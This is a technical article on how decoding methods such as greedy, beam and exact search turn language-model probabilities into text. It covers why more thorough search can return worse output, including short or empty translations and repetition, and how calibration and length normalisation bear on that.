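# When searching for a language model's most probable output makes the output worse: miscalibration, Goodhart's law and decoding

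## How text is chosen from a model's probabilities, and what calibration means

A language model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a French sentence to translate or an article to summarise, and assigns a probability to every text it could output. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to choose one output. Many decoding procedures look for the most probable output, on the assumption that it is also the best translation or summary, or close to it.

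The assumption that more probable text is better works up to a point. In machine translation and several other tasks, researchers have found that a more thorough search returns text that is more probable but worse. Translation researchers call this the beam search curse, after the search method that most translation systems have used. Similarly, people who push hard on a measurable stand-in for what they want can end up with less of what they want. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate, picking the highest of many slightly wrong scores may tend to select ones that are too high, or the most probable text may be the wrong thing to look for even with perfect probabilities. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model calculates the probability of a whole output, how a search uses that probability, and what it means for a probability to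 be accurate.

### From tokens to likelihood

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the input and the tokens so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and an output is complete only when it ends with this token, so the model predicts when to stop the same way it predicts the next word.

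The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, write it for translation as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the output, the last being the end-of-sequence token. This product is the output's likelihood.

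Likelihood shrinks as an output grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of ten tokens has a likelihood of about 0.35, one of twenty tokens about 0.12 and one of fifty about 0.005. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that this has no exceptions: the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities never outputs exactly 1, so each added token lowers the total. (In practice programs add up logarithms of probabilities, which are all negative, and the sum falls with each token.)

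Short outputs do not always win, because a good model gives a tiny probability to the end-of-sequence token before the translation is complete. But that probability may still be too high. The fifty-token output above has a probability of about 0.005, so it loses to an empty output if the model gives even 0.01 to stopping immediately. Some systems therefore adjust the score for length, for instance by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. The raw probability is also hard to interpret as a measure of confidence because, as Kumar and Sarawagi note, the probability of a whole translation is usually very small and depends on length and on how difficult the source sentence is.

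### Choosing one output

There are too many candidate outputs to list. Stahlberg and Byrne observe that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Decoding procedures differ in how much of this space they cover.

Suppose a model is translating the French phrase "un chien", which usually means "a dog" and sometimes "one dog". The probabilities below are invented and omit tokens with negligible probability. After each two-word phrase, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to stopping and 0.10 to continuing.

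| Output | First token | Second token | End of sequence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| The hound | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| The pup | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| A dog | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.202 |
| A hound | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.086 |
| One dog | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.227 |
| One hound | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises an earlier choice. It picks "The" (0.40), then "dog" (0.50), then the end-of-sequence token, and returns "The dog" with a likelihood of 0.180.

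Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step. This number is the beam width. With a width of 2, the search first keeps "The" (0.40) and "A" (0.32) and drops "One" (0.28). It then extends both with every possible next token, compares the products, and keeps the two most probable, "A dog" (0.224) and "The dog" (0.200). It extends these too, and stops when the most probable item on its list is a complete output. The result is the complete output "A dog" (0.202), which is more probable than the output greedy decoding found. Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1. Kumar and Sarawagi give 4 to 12 as the typical range of beam widths in translation.

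The single most probable output is called the mode, and beam search with a width of 2 has missed it because "One" was not among the two most probable first tokens. Exact search is guaranteed to find it. Stahlberg and Byrne's version first runs beam search and takes the likelihood of the result as a floor, here 0.202. It then follows one branch at a time, until the branch ends or its running product drops below the floor. Abandoning a branch at that point is safe because further tokens cannot raise the product. "The" passes at 0.40, but the search drops all its continuations because they are at 0.200 or less. "A dog" reaches the floor and does not beat it. "One dog" finishes at 0.227, and no other branch can match that. The method is too slow for everyday use on real sentences, but researchers can use it to find out what the mode is.

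*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a search error as the decoder's failure to find the highest-scoring translation. In a model error, the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Beam search with a width of 2 made a search error when it returned "A dog", and the model made a model error when it gave "One dog" the highest probability. The two errors cancelled out, so the reader got the right translation. With a width of 3, beam search finds "One dog", which removes the search error but gives the reader the wrong translation.

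Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of looking for a maximum. It adds the token to the text and repeats until it draws the end-of-sequence token. In the plain form, called ancestral sampling, each output appears as often as its probability implies, so about 23 outputs out of 100 are "One dog", 18 are "The dog" and 10 are longer than two words. Many systems adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. They divide the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, first-token probabilities of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 become roughly 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

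The choice of procedure depends on the task. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, reports that greedy decoding and narrow beam search remain popular, while people who use a model through a company's programming interface increasingly sample. OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search at the time. Most of the evidence on the beam search curse comes from translation models that are small by current standards, so it may not apply to today's chatbots.

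### What it means for a probability to be accurate

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with how often it is right. If it makes ten predictions, each with a probability of 0.8, eight of them should be correct. If only six are, the model is overconfident; if all ten are, it is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

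$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the probability that the model attached to its prediction, usually called its confidence.

No finite set of predictions is large enough to check this at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

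$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

There are $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and the other two terms are the share of that bin's predictions that are correct and their average confidence. In another set of ten predictions, five have a confidence of 0.9, five have a confidence of 0.6, and four in each group are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Over all ten, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.8, a gap of only 0.05, because overconfidence in the first bin offsets underconfidence in the second. The ECE avoids this by using the absolute value of each gap, but the same offsetting can still happen inside a single bin, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

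A reliability plot graphs the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the first bin (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.8) is below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident there, and the second (confidence 0.6, accuracy 0.8) is above it, which means the model is underconfident. The plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

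Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but also much more overconfident. This is not true of neural networks in general, though people still quote it as if it were. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which some later image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

A model that generates text makes many predictions per output, and the word "calibration" has come to cover several properties of them.

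**Token calibration** is agreement between next-token probabilities and how often those tokens are correct, measured after correct preceding text. Kumar and Sarawagi measured it by giving the model a human translation up to some point and comparing its next-token predictions with the token the human wrote. Standard ECE uses only the model's top token, but beam search also relies on the second- and third-ranked tokens. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore used a weighted ECE, which includes every token in proportion to its probability, so their figures are not directly comparable with standard ones.

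**Inference calibration** is the same agreement measured when the preceding text was generated by the model itself. Models work this way in actual use, so a bad token becomes part of the context for the next one. Inference calibration is harder to measure because a generated translation may not match the human one word for word. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) solves this with translation error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the human translation. Those edits show whether each generated token is correct, substituted or inserted.

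**Sequence likelihood calibration** means training a model so that better outputs get higher likelihood. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues had a model generate several candidates for each input, scored each candidate by its similarity to the human-written text, and trained the model further so that the more similar candidates became more likely. This method concerns the order of the outputs, so it isn't calibration in the older sense, which requires events given a probability of 0.2 to happen one time in five.

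None of these properties guarantees another. Token calibration and inference calibration are measured on different contexts, and a model can be well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on the other. Wang and colleagues found that an English–German model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points after correct preceding text and 15.83 after the model's own text. Some of that difference probably comes from how errors are counted, since an acceptable translation that differs from the single human version will contain many tokens that count as errors. Good inference calibration doesn't guarantee good token calibration either, because human text contains many contexts that the model never produces, and calibration on the contexts it tends to produce is little evidence of calibration on those.

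Probabilities that match frequencies do not rank outputs by quality either. Suppose 40 out of 100 translators render a sentence in the same flat but serviceable way, and each of the other 60 writes a different, better version. A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would give the flat version a likelihood of 0.40 and each better one 0.01, so its worst translation would rank first by likelihood. The model would still be calibrated when continuing human text, and when continuing its own text too, provided "correct" means what a translator would write next.

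A model can also rank outputs correctly by quality and still get their frequencies wrong. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match how often people write them and also rank them by quality. If we square these numbers and rescale them to add up to 1, they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order hasn't changed, but the model is now overconfident. So when a paper reports that calibration did or did not cure the beam search curse, readers first need to know which definition of calibration the paper uses.

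### The proxy, the goal and the scores in between

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. The economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types and describes them in terms of a goal and a proxy, the measurable score that someone optimises in place of the goal. In decoding, the proxy is likelihood and the goal is the quality of the output, as a competent reader would judge it. Welleck and colleagues similarly describe the model's probability as a proxy for what the user would find acceptable. Likelihood can be a decent guide to quality among ordinary candidates but a poor one among the few most likely, which are the ones a strong search returns.

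Asking competent readers to judge quality is slow and expensive, so most experiments on decoding use an automatic score. BLEU, the usual score for translation, runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation, and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures, also called ROUGE, that count the word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with summaries written by people.

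The main weakness of both scores is that they measure overlap in wording, not meaning. If the reference is "The meeting was put off until Monday", the sentence "They postponed the meeting to Monday" shares only three words with it, even though it means the same. "The meeting was not put off until Monday" shares all seven and means the opposite. A gap of less than about one BLEU point is also weak evidence that one system is better than another.

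BLEU and ROUGE are therefore proxies as well, and newer automatic metrics have not removed the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from an annual translation competition, warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use estimated quality to choose among candidates, and says that a human evaluation will replace the ranking. How much this matters for the search experiments depends on the size of the effect. An empty translation is bad by any standard, but readers might not notice a drop of 0.3 BLEU points.

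## How output quality falls as search finds more probable text

The main measurements of the beam search curse date from 2017 to 2021. Any explanation has to fit them, including the findings that how much quality falls varies greatly between languages, and that adjusting for length removes the fall in some systems but not in others.

### BLEU at different beam widths

Before neural networks took over translation, systems pieced translations together from stored pairs of phrases. Widening the beam usually raised both the model's score and the quality of the output, though with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural systems did not follow this pattern. They ran the University of Edinburgh's systems for eight language pairs, from a 2016 translation competition, at beam widths from 1 to 1,000. The table gives some of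 their BLEU scores. In the "raw" rows, the search ranks outputs by likelihood alone, and in the "normalised" rows, it ranks them by log-likelihood divided by output length.

| Beam width | 1 | 4 | 12 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, raw | 35.7 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| German–English, normalised | 35.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| English–German, raw | 26.8 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
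| English–German, normalised | 26.8 | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| Russian–English, normalised | 25.5 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 25.9 |

With raw likelihood, the best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Losses just past the peak were small. German–English dropped by 0.6 BLEU points between widths 4 and 50, a difference small enough that BLEU is weak evidence. By width 500 it had lost 2.3 points and was worse than greedy decoding. Russian–English fell much sooner, from 26.9 at width 4 to 24.1 at width 50.

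Normalising for length raised the best score in five of the eight pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them. German–English then held steady at 37.6 up to a width of 1,000, but Russian–English still lost three points, ending at 24.8. Koehn and Knowles attribute the fall in scores mainly to shorter translations, which fits the German–English results well. Russian–English may have another cause as well, or dividing by length may be too crude a correction.

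BLEU penalises short outputs directly, so part of the fall could come from the metric. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore also used COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality and agrees with human judges better than BLEU does. Widening the beam from 5 to 100 in the paper's larger English–German model lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 27.4 and COMET from 0.498 to 0.426. The smaller German–English model scored 33.5 BLEU at both widths, so a wider beam doesn't always lower BLEU, even among models of the same kind.

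Of the 3,004 English–German test sentences, 1,968 had the same BLEU score at both beam widths, 506 scored higher with the wider beam and 530 scored lower. The overall score still fell by 1.5 points because some of the losses were large. BLEU tended to drop more for sentences that gained more likelihood from the wider beam, so the damage was concentrated where the search found a much more probable translation.

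### Why wider beams return shorter translations

Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, explained how a wider beam leads to shorter output. In their Chinese–English system, BLEU gradually declined and translations got shorter as the beam width increased past 3.

A wider beam reaches the end-of-sequence token sooner. Suppose that at the first step this token has a probability of 0.01 and ranks fifteenth. A beam of 5 discards it, which rules out an empty output, but a beam of 20 keeps it. The same can happen at any later step, where stopping early leaves out a clause. Yang and colleagues found that, on average, the search first met the end-of-sequence token steadily earlier as the beam widened.

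Once a short output is on the list, it has an advantage because unfinished candidates lose probability with each new token. Yang and colleagues plotted the 242 complete outputs that a beam of 80 produced for one source sentence, and the shorter ones clearly had higher likelihoods. Widening the beam therefore adds short candidates to the list, and ranking by likelihood then picks the shortest.

The effect on BLEU is easy to calculate. BLEU multiplies its count of matching words by a penalty of

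$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - 1/r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference. At a width of 5 the Chinese–English system had a ratio of 0.87, which gives a penalty of 0.86 and takes about 14% off the score. At a ratio of 0.75 the penalty would be 0.72. Yang and colleagues argue that this is more than a quirk of the metric, since a translation three-quarters as long as it should be must have left something out.

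If output quality falls because the outputs are too short, correcting their length should prevent the fall. To test this, researchers trained a small network to predict the right length from the source sentence, then ranked outputs by average log-likelihood per token, minus a penalty for falling short of the predicted length. On their development set, BLEU rose from 39.35 at beam widths of about 15 to 39.97 at widths of about 40. Ranking by raw likelihood at width 5 had scored 36.45. In this system, a wider search helped as long as the ranking did not reward short outputs. However, the test covered only one small model translating in one direction, and the widths stayed well below the 200 or more at which Russian–English translation quality fell even with length-normalised scores.

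### Improbable beginnings

Some of the bad outputs that wide beams find are not short. *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) found that in translation, summarisation and image captioning, wider beams more often return outputs with a very improbable token near the beginning, followed by tokens that are each highly probable given what came before. Greedy decoding never takes the improbable token, and a narrow beam soon drops it. A wide beam keeps it long enough for the highly probable tokens that follow to make the whole sequence more probable than its competitors.

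Cohen and Beck measure how far beam search strays from the most probable token at each step by the gap in log-probability between that token and the one chosen. Outputs with large early gaps were more likely to score badly than less probable outputs without them. When they barred beam search from choosing tokens with large gaps, quality stopped falling as the beam widened. An early end-of-sequence token can produce the same pattern. It is improbable where it occurs, but the whole output can still be highly probable because no later tokens reduce the product of the probabilities. The success of the constraint shows that large-gap choices lower quality, but it doesn't show which probabilities are wrong, since a beam that must stay close to the most probable token behaves more like greedy decoding whatever the model's faults.

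*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) gives an example in which a wider search finds a more probable but worse translation. A multilingual model had to translate a French sentence meaning "we now have an excellent relationship" into German, a language pair it had not seen in training. It produced German with a beam width of 5 but English with a width of 20. The first English token had a probability of only about 0.03, but each English word after it was easy to predict. The English candidate dropped out of the top five at the fourth step, so the search with width 5 discarded it. The wider search kept it, and it was back in first place by the seventh step and finished with a higher likelihood than the German translation.

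This happened often enough to drag down the average:

| Direction | Beam width | BLEU | Output in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–French | 5 | 17.3 | 23.1% |
| German–French | 10 | 16.1 | 31.7% |
| German–French | 20 | 14.3 | 41.4% |
| Czech–German | 5 | 15.4 | 12.3% |
| Czech–German | 10 | 15.0 | 17.4% |
| Czech–German | 20 | 14.2 | 22.0% |

Many of the wrong-language outputs were near copies of the source. For French–German, the share of outputs left in French rose from 29.4% at beam width 5 to 45.5% at width 20. Length cannot explain this, since a copied sentence is about as long as a translated one. When Yang, Lee and Tadepalli added a score from a separate program that identifies languages, BLEU no longer fell as the beam widened, and German–French BLEU at width 5 rose to 20.7. They suspect that the model is poorly calibrated late in the sentence, when it is continuing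 text it has generated itself (inference calibration), but they did not measure this.

### Exact search and the empty translation

Even a beam of 1,000 covers a tiny part of the possible outputs. Wide beams might therefore produce bad translations only because they miss an excellent one that is more probable. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this in 2019 by running exact search, which always returns the mode, on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test. They used a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

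| Method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty output, meaning that the model gave a higher probability to stopping immediately than to any translation. Beam search at practical widths never returned these empty outputs, because it failed to find them. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

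Long sentences were the worst affected, as one would expect, since each additional token lowers an output's likelihood. The mode was empty for nearly all sources above 40 tokens. Other architectures had the same problem, with an empty mode for 47.7% of the test set in a recurrent network, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger Transformer, which was also the best translator of the group.

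These results rule out poor search as the cause of the fall. If search errors caused it, removing them would restore quality. But exact search makes no such errors, and its output is nearly useless, while greedy decoding misses the mode for almost three-quarters of the sentences and translates reasonably well. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". The cause must be the probabilities themselves, the selection of the highest of them, or the choice of the mode as the goal, and the experiment doesn't show which.

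Stahlberg and Byrne's follow-up tests show that much of the loss in quality comes from length. Banning outputs shorter than a quarter of the source did not help much, because many of the most probable outputs that remained were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Fixing the length worked far better. These searches are slow, so they report results only for the 48.3% of sentences whose searches finished in time, which are probably the easier ones. On that subset, beam search with a width of 10 scored 37.0 BLEU and unrestricted exact search scored 27.2. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted to outputs as long as the beam search result, and 37.9 when restricted to outputs as long as the human reference.

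Dividing by length gave similar results, with 36.3 for beam search and 36.4 for exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne stress that neither matches the 37.0 of ordinary beam search, and take this as a sign that normalisation does not fix the model's basic fault. They may be right, but the comparison between 36.3 and 36.4 matters more for the beam search curse, because it shows that exact search did no worse than beam search on these sentences once the score no longer favoured short outputs.

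He and colleagues repeated the exact search in 2023, again excluding outputs shorter than a quarter of the source, and found a larger remaining gap between exact search and beam search. On 2,319 English–German sentences, exact search scored 27.33 BLEU and beam search with a width of 5 scored 30.49. Beam search had found the most probable permitted output for about 70% of the sentences, so the difference in score came from the other 30% or so.

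To make the model's errors as small as possible, they also trained a model without the usual safeguards against memorising and tested it on 2,000 sentences from its own training data, where it predicted about 95% of tokens correctly. Exact search still scored lower, at 52.47 against 53.80, but the gap had shrunk from 3.16 points to 1.33, so a closer fit to the data appears to help. In most cases the human translation was also less probable than the output of beam search, even though the model had trained on that translation. In one example, the model wrote "the economic situation of the countries concerned" where the human had written "in the countries concerned", and that one-word difference made the human version about ninety times less probable.

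### Repetition and human ratings in open-ended text

A model has much more freedom when it continues a story or an article than when it translates, and searching for high-likelihood continuations tends to produce repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) studied this with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. The model continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and a text counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By this measure, 74% of greedy outputs, 29% of beam search outputs (width 16) and 0.28% of human texts were repetitive.

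Repetition loops reinforce themselves because each time a phrase appears, the model assigns a higher probability to its appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues saw this with the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. After a few repetitions the next one is close to certain, so repeating the phrase barely lowers the text's likelihood, whereas saying something new lowers it a lot.

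Better search would not have found the human continuations, because the model assigned them much lower probability than the beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.48 for the beam search output and 12.38 for the human text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so these values correspond to average probabilities of about 0.68 and 0.08.

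Beam search repeated itself less than greedy decoding, even though it finds more probable text. Repetition also fell as the beam widened, and Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to the texts getting shorter, which left less room for loops. On one of their prompts, GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL stopped immediately at widths of 64 and above. Open-ended generation can therefore produce the same empty output that exact search found in translation.

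Counting loops detects only one kind of bad writing. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods, on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap.

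Their examples include texts from both sides of the peak. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, and one that soon began copying the prompt had −14. After another prompt, a string of gibberish had −229. All these texts are roughly the same length, so brevity doesn't explain the drop in quality at the highest likelihoods here.

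For a single prompt, fewer than 0.5% of the texts that the model produced by plain sampling lay beyond the peak. Sampling will therefore rarely produce such texts, but a search for the most probable text leads directly to them. The curve is rough because it rests on 20 points, each the average of five texts from one 2019 model, and the peak would be elsewhere for other models and lengths. Zhang and colleagues do not try to explain the decline. They tested a procedure that discarded everything beyond the peak and favoured the most probable of the remaining texts, but it still performed poorly compared with methods that sample token by token.

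### How current systems decode

Developers of translation systems mostly avoid the problem by keeping the beam narrow. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the typical beam width in production. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text from large language models, and widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough for beam search. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but warns that it tends to produce repetitive text.

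Beam search still works well within this narrow range, including with large models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared a beam of 5 with sampling for translation by language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found beam search slower but consistently better. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) recommends a beam of 5 as a cure for repetition. This is partly consistent with the GPT-2 results, because GPT-2 also repeated itself less with a moderate beam than with greedy decoding.

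Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) ran the most direct recent test of beam width in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*. They tested NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and Tower+ 9B, a large language model with extra training for translation, at widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The best width varied widely between target languages, and languages with certain grammatical features gained more from a wider search. The researchers left out wider beams because the studies of 2017 and 2019 had found them ineffective, so their results cannot show whether a current model would lose quality at a width of 100, as older models did.

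Evidence on larger models comes mainly from other kinds of experiment. Some researchers have computed exact modes for 7-billion-parameter models, and others have applied beam search to reasoning steps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) found that widening the beam in reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it when perplexity was the score.

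## The view that miscalibrated token probabilities cause the fall

If a wider beam finds text that is more probable but worse, the model's probabilities may be wrong, and more accurate ones would rank a good translation first. Kumar and Sarawagi argued this in 2019 and describe their paper as the first to blame the beam search curse on poor calibration. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) had already reported a similar result in speech recognition. An overconfident recogniser made fewer errors at a higher temperature, while one whose training discouraged overconfidence did not improve.

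Kumar and Sarawagi's claim is about token calibration, which researchers measure by giving the model the correct preceding text. Later tests of the idea often used inference calibration or other measures, so their results do not straightforwardly support or refute the original claim.

### How one wrong probability can change the winner

Kumar and Sarawagi illustrate their argument with an input whose correct translation is "That's awesome". At the first step, the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, when accurate values would be 0.7 and 0.3. At the second step, the model accurately gives "awesome" a probability of 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's".

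| Output | Likelihood with the model's first step | Likelihood with an accurate first step |
|---|---|---|
| It's ok | 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 | 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.273 |
| That's awesome | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.420 |

Greedy decoding takes "That's" and gets the right answer. Beam search with a width of 2 also keeps "It's", finds that "It's ok" is slightly more probable, and returns the wrong answer. Correcting the token probabilities at the first step makes the right answer the more probable one.

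The model ranked the two possible first words correctly. An image classifier makes only one prediction, so this kind of error would not change its answer. A translation model multiplies each probability by later ones, so their size matters as well as their order. Kumar and Sarawagi argue that a wide beam keeps more partial outputs whose probabilities are too high, and any of these could displace the right one.

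The example shows that miscalibration can produce the curse, but it relies on a near tie and on underconfidence, since the model gives its top word a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7. Overconfidence at that step would have kept the right answer ahead, but it can still do harm at a later step, for instance if the model gave "ok" 0.91 when its true probability was lower.

### Measurements on six translation models

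Kumar and Sarawagi measured six publicly available models, five recurrent networks and one Transformer. The models' weighted ECE ranged from 2.9 percentage points for the Transformer to 9.8 for an English–Vietnamese model. In that model's top confidence bin, average confidence was 0.98 and accuracy was 0.82. This surprised Kumar and Sarawagi because the models were continuing correct text, as in training, and the usual training objective is lowest when probabilities match frequencies.

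The recurrent models were all overconfident, while the Transformer was slightly underconfident, probably because its developers had trained it with label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing spreads a small share of the target, usually 0.1, evenly over the vocabulary, which leaves about 0.9 for the correct token.

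The end-of-sequence token was the worst calibrated. When a four-layer English–German model predicted the end of a sentence with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. The recurrent models gave this token too much probability, which can make translations too short, but the Transformer gave it too little.

Calibration also tended to be worse where the model's attention was spread out. Attention is the weights that a translation model puts on the source tokens as it produces each output token. Spread-out weights suggest uncertainty about which part of the source to translate, but the output probabilities do not reflect this uncertainty. In the English–Vietnamese model, ECE was 13.0 points where attention was spread out and 9.0 where it was concentrated. One German–English model showed the opposite pattern over all its predictions, with an ECE of 2.3 where attention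 was spread out and 3.8 where it was concentrated.

### Recalibrating the models

Kumar and Sarawagi then corrected the probabilities of the finished models without retraining them. The correction has two steps. The first lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token (EOS) when the model has not yet covered much of the source:

$$l'_{t,y} = l_{t,y} + [y = \text{EOS}]\,\log \sigma\bigl(w_1(c_t - w_2)\bigr)$$

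Here $l_{t,y}$ is the log-probability of token $y$ at step $t$, and the bracket equals 1 for the end token and 0 for all others. Coverage, $c_t$, is the share of source tokens that have received more than a set amount of attention so far. The function $\sigma$ gives a value between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is negative and can only lower the end token's score. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the end token's weight falls to a tenth of its previous value.

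The second step applies a temperature that varies from token to token:

$$\frac{1}{T_{t,y}} = g(a_t)\, h(l'_{t,y})$$

where $a_t$ measures how spread out the attention is, and $g$ and $h$ are tiny neural networks with three units per hidden layer. The program multiplies each $l'_{t,y}$ by this value and converts the results back into probabilities. Kumar and Sarawagi fitted all the parameters to make correct tokens as probable as possible on a set drawn half from training data and half from development data.

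The table shows each model's weighted ECE on test data and how many BLEU points the model lost on development data when the beam width increased from 10 to 80 (only from 4 to 12 for the Transformer).

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BLEU loss before | BLEU loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| English–German, four layers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| English–German, eight layers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
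| German–English, larger design | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| German–English, simpler design | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| English–German Transformer | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The loss shrank in five models and grew slightly in one. The average loss fell from 0.65 to 0.33 points. Kumar and Sarawagi say some loss remains because the models are still not perfectly calibrated.

### Weaknesses in the inference

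Only the Transformer's original loss exceeded one BLEU point, and smaller differences are weak evidence. The development data used for the beam comparison was also used to fit the correction. Because the correction had so few parameters, this probably did not distort the results much, but a separate test set would have been better.

If miscalibration caused the loss, the worst-calibrated models should lose the most, and those whose calibration improved most should recover the most. Neither happened. The Transformer started with the lowest ECE but had the largest loss, even though its beam was widened far less. Its ECE then fell by only 1.2 points, but its loss shrank by more than any other model's. The eight-layer English–German model's ECE fell by more than half, but its loss grew.

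Kumar and Sarawagi also tried to measure calibration over whole outputs. They drew 100 samples from each model, used them to predict the BLEU score of its translation, and compared the prediction with the actual score. Recalibration reduced the gap in all the recurrent models, for example from 7.3 to 0.9 for English–Vietnamese. It relieved the beam search curse most in the Transformer, but the Transformer's gap stayed at 98.8 because its samples were almost identical.

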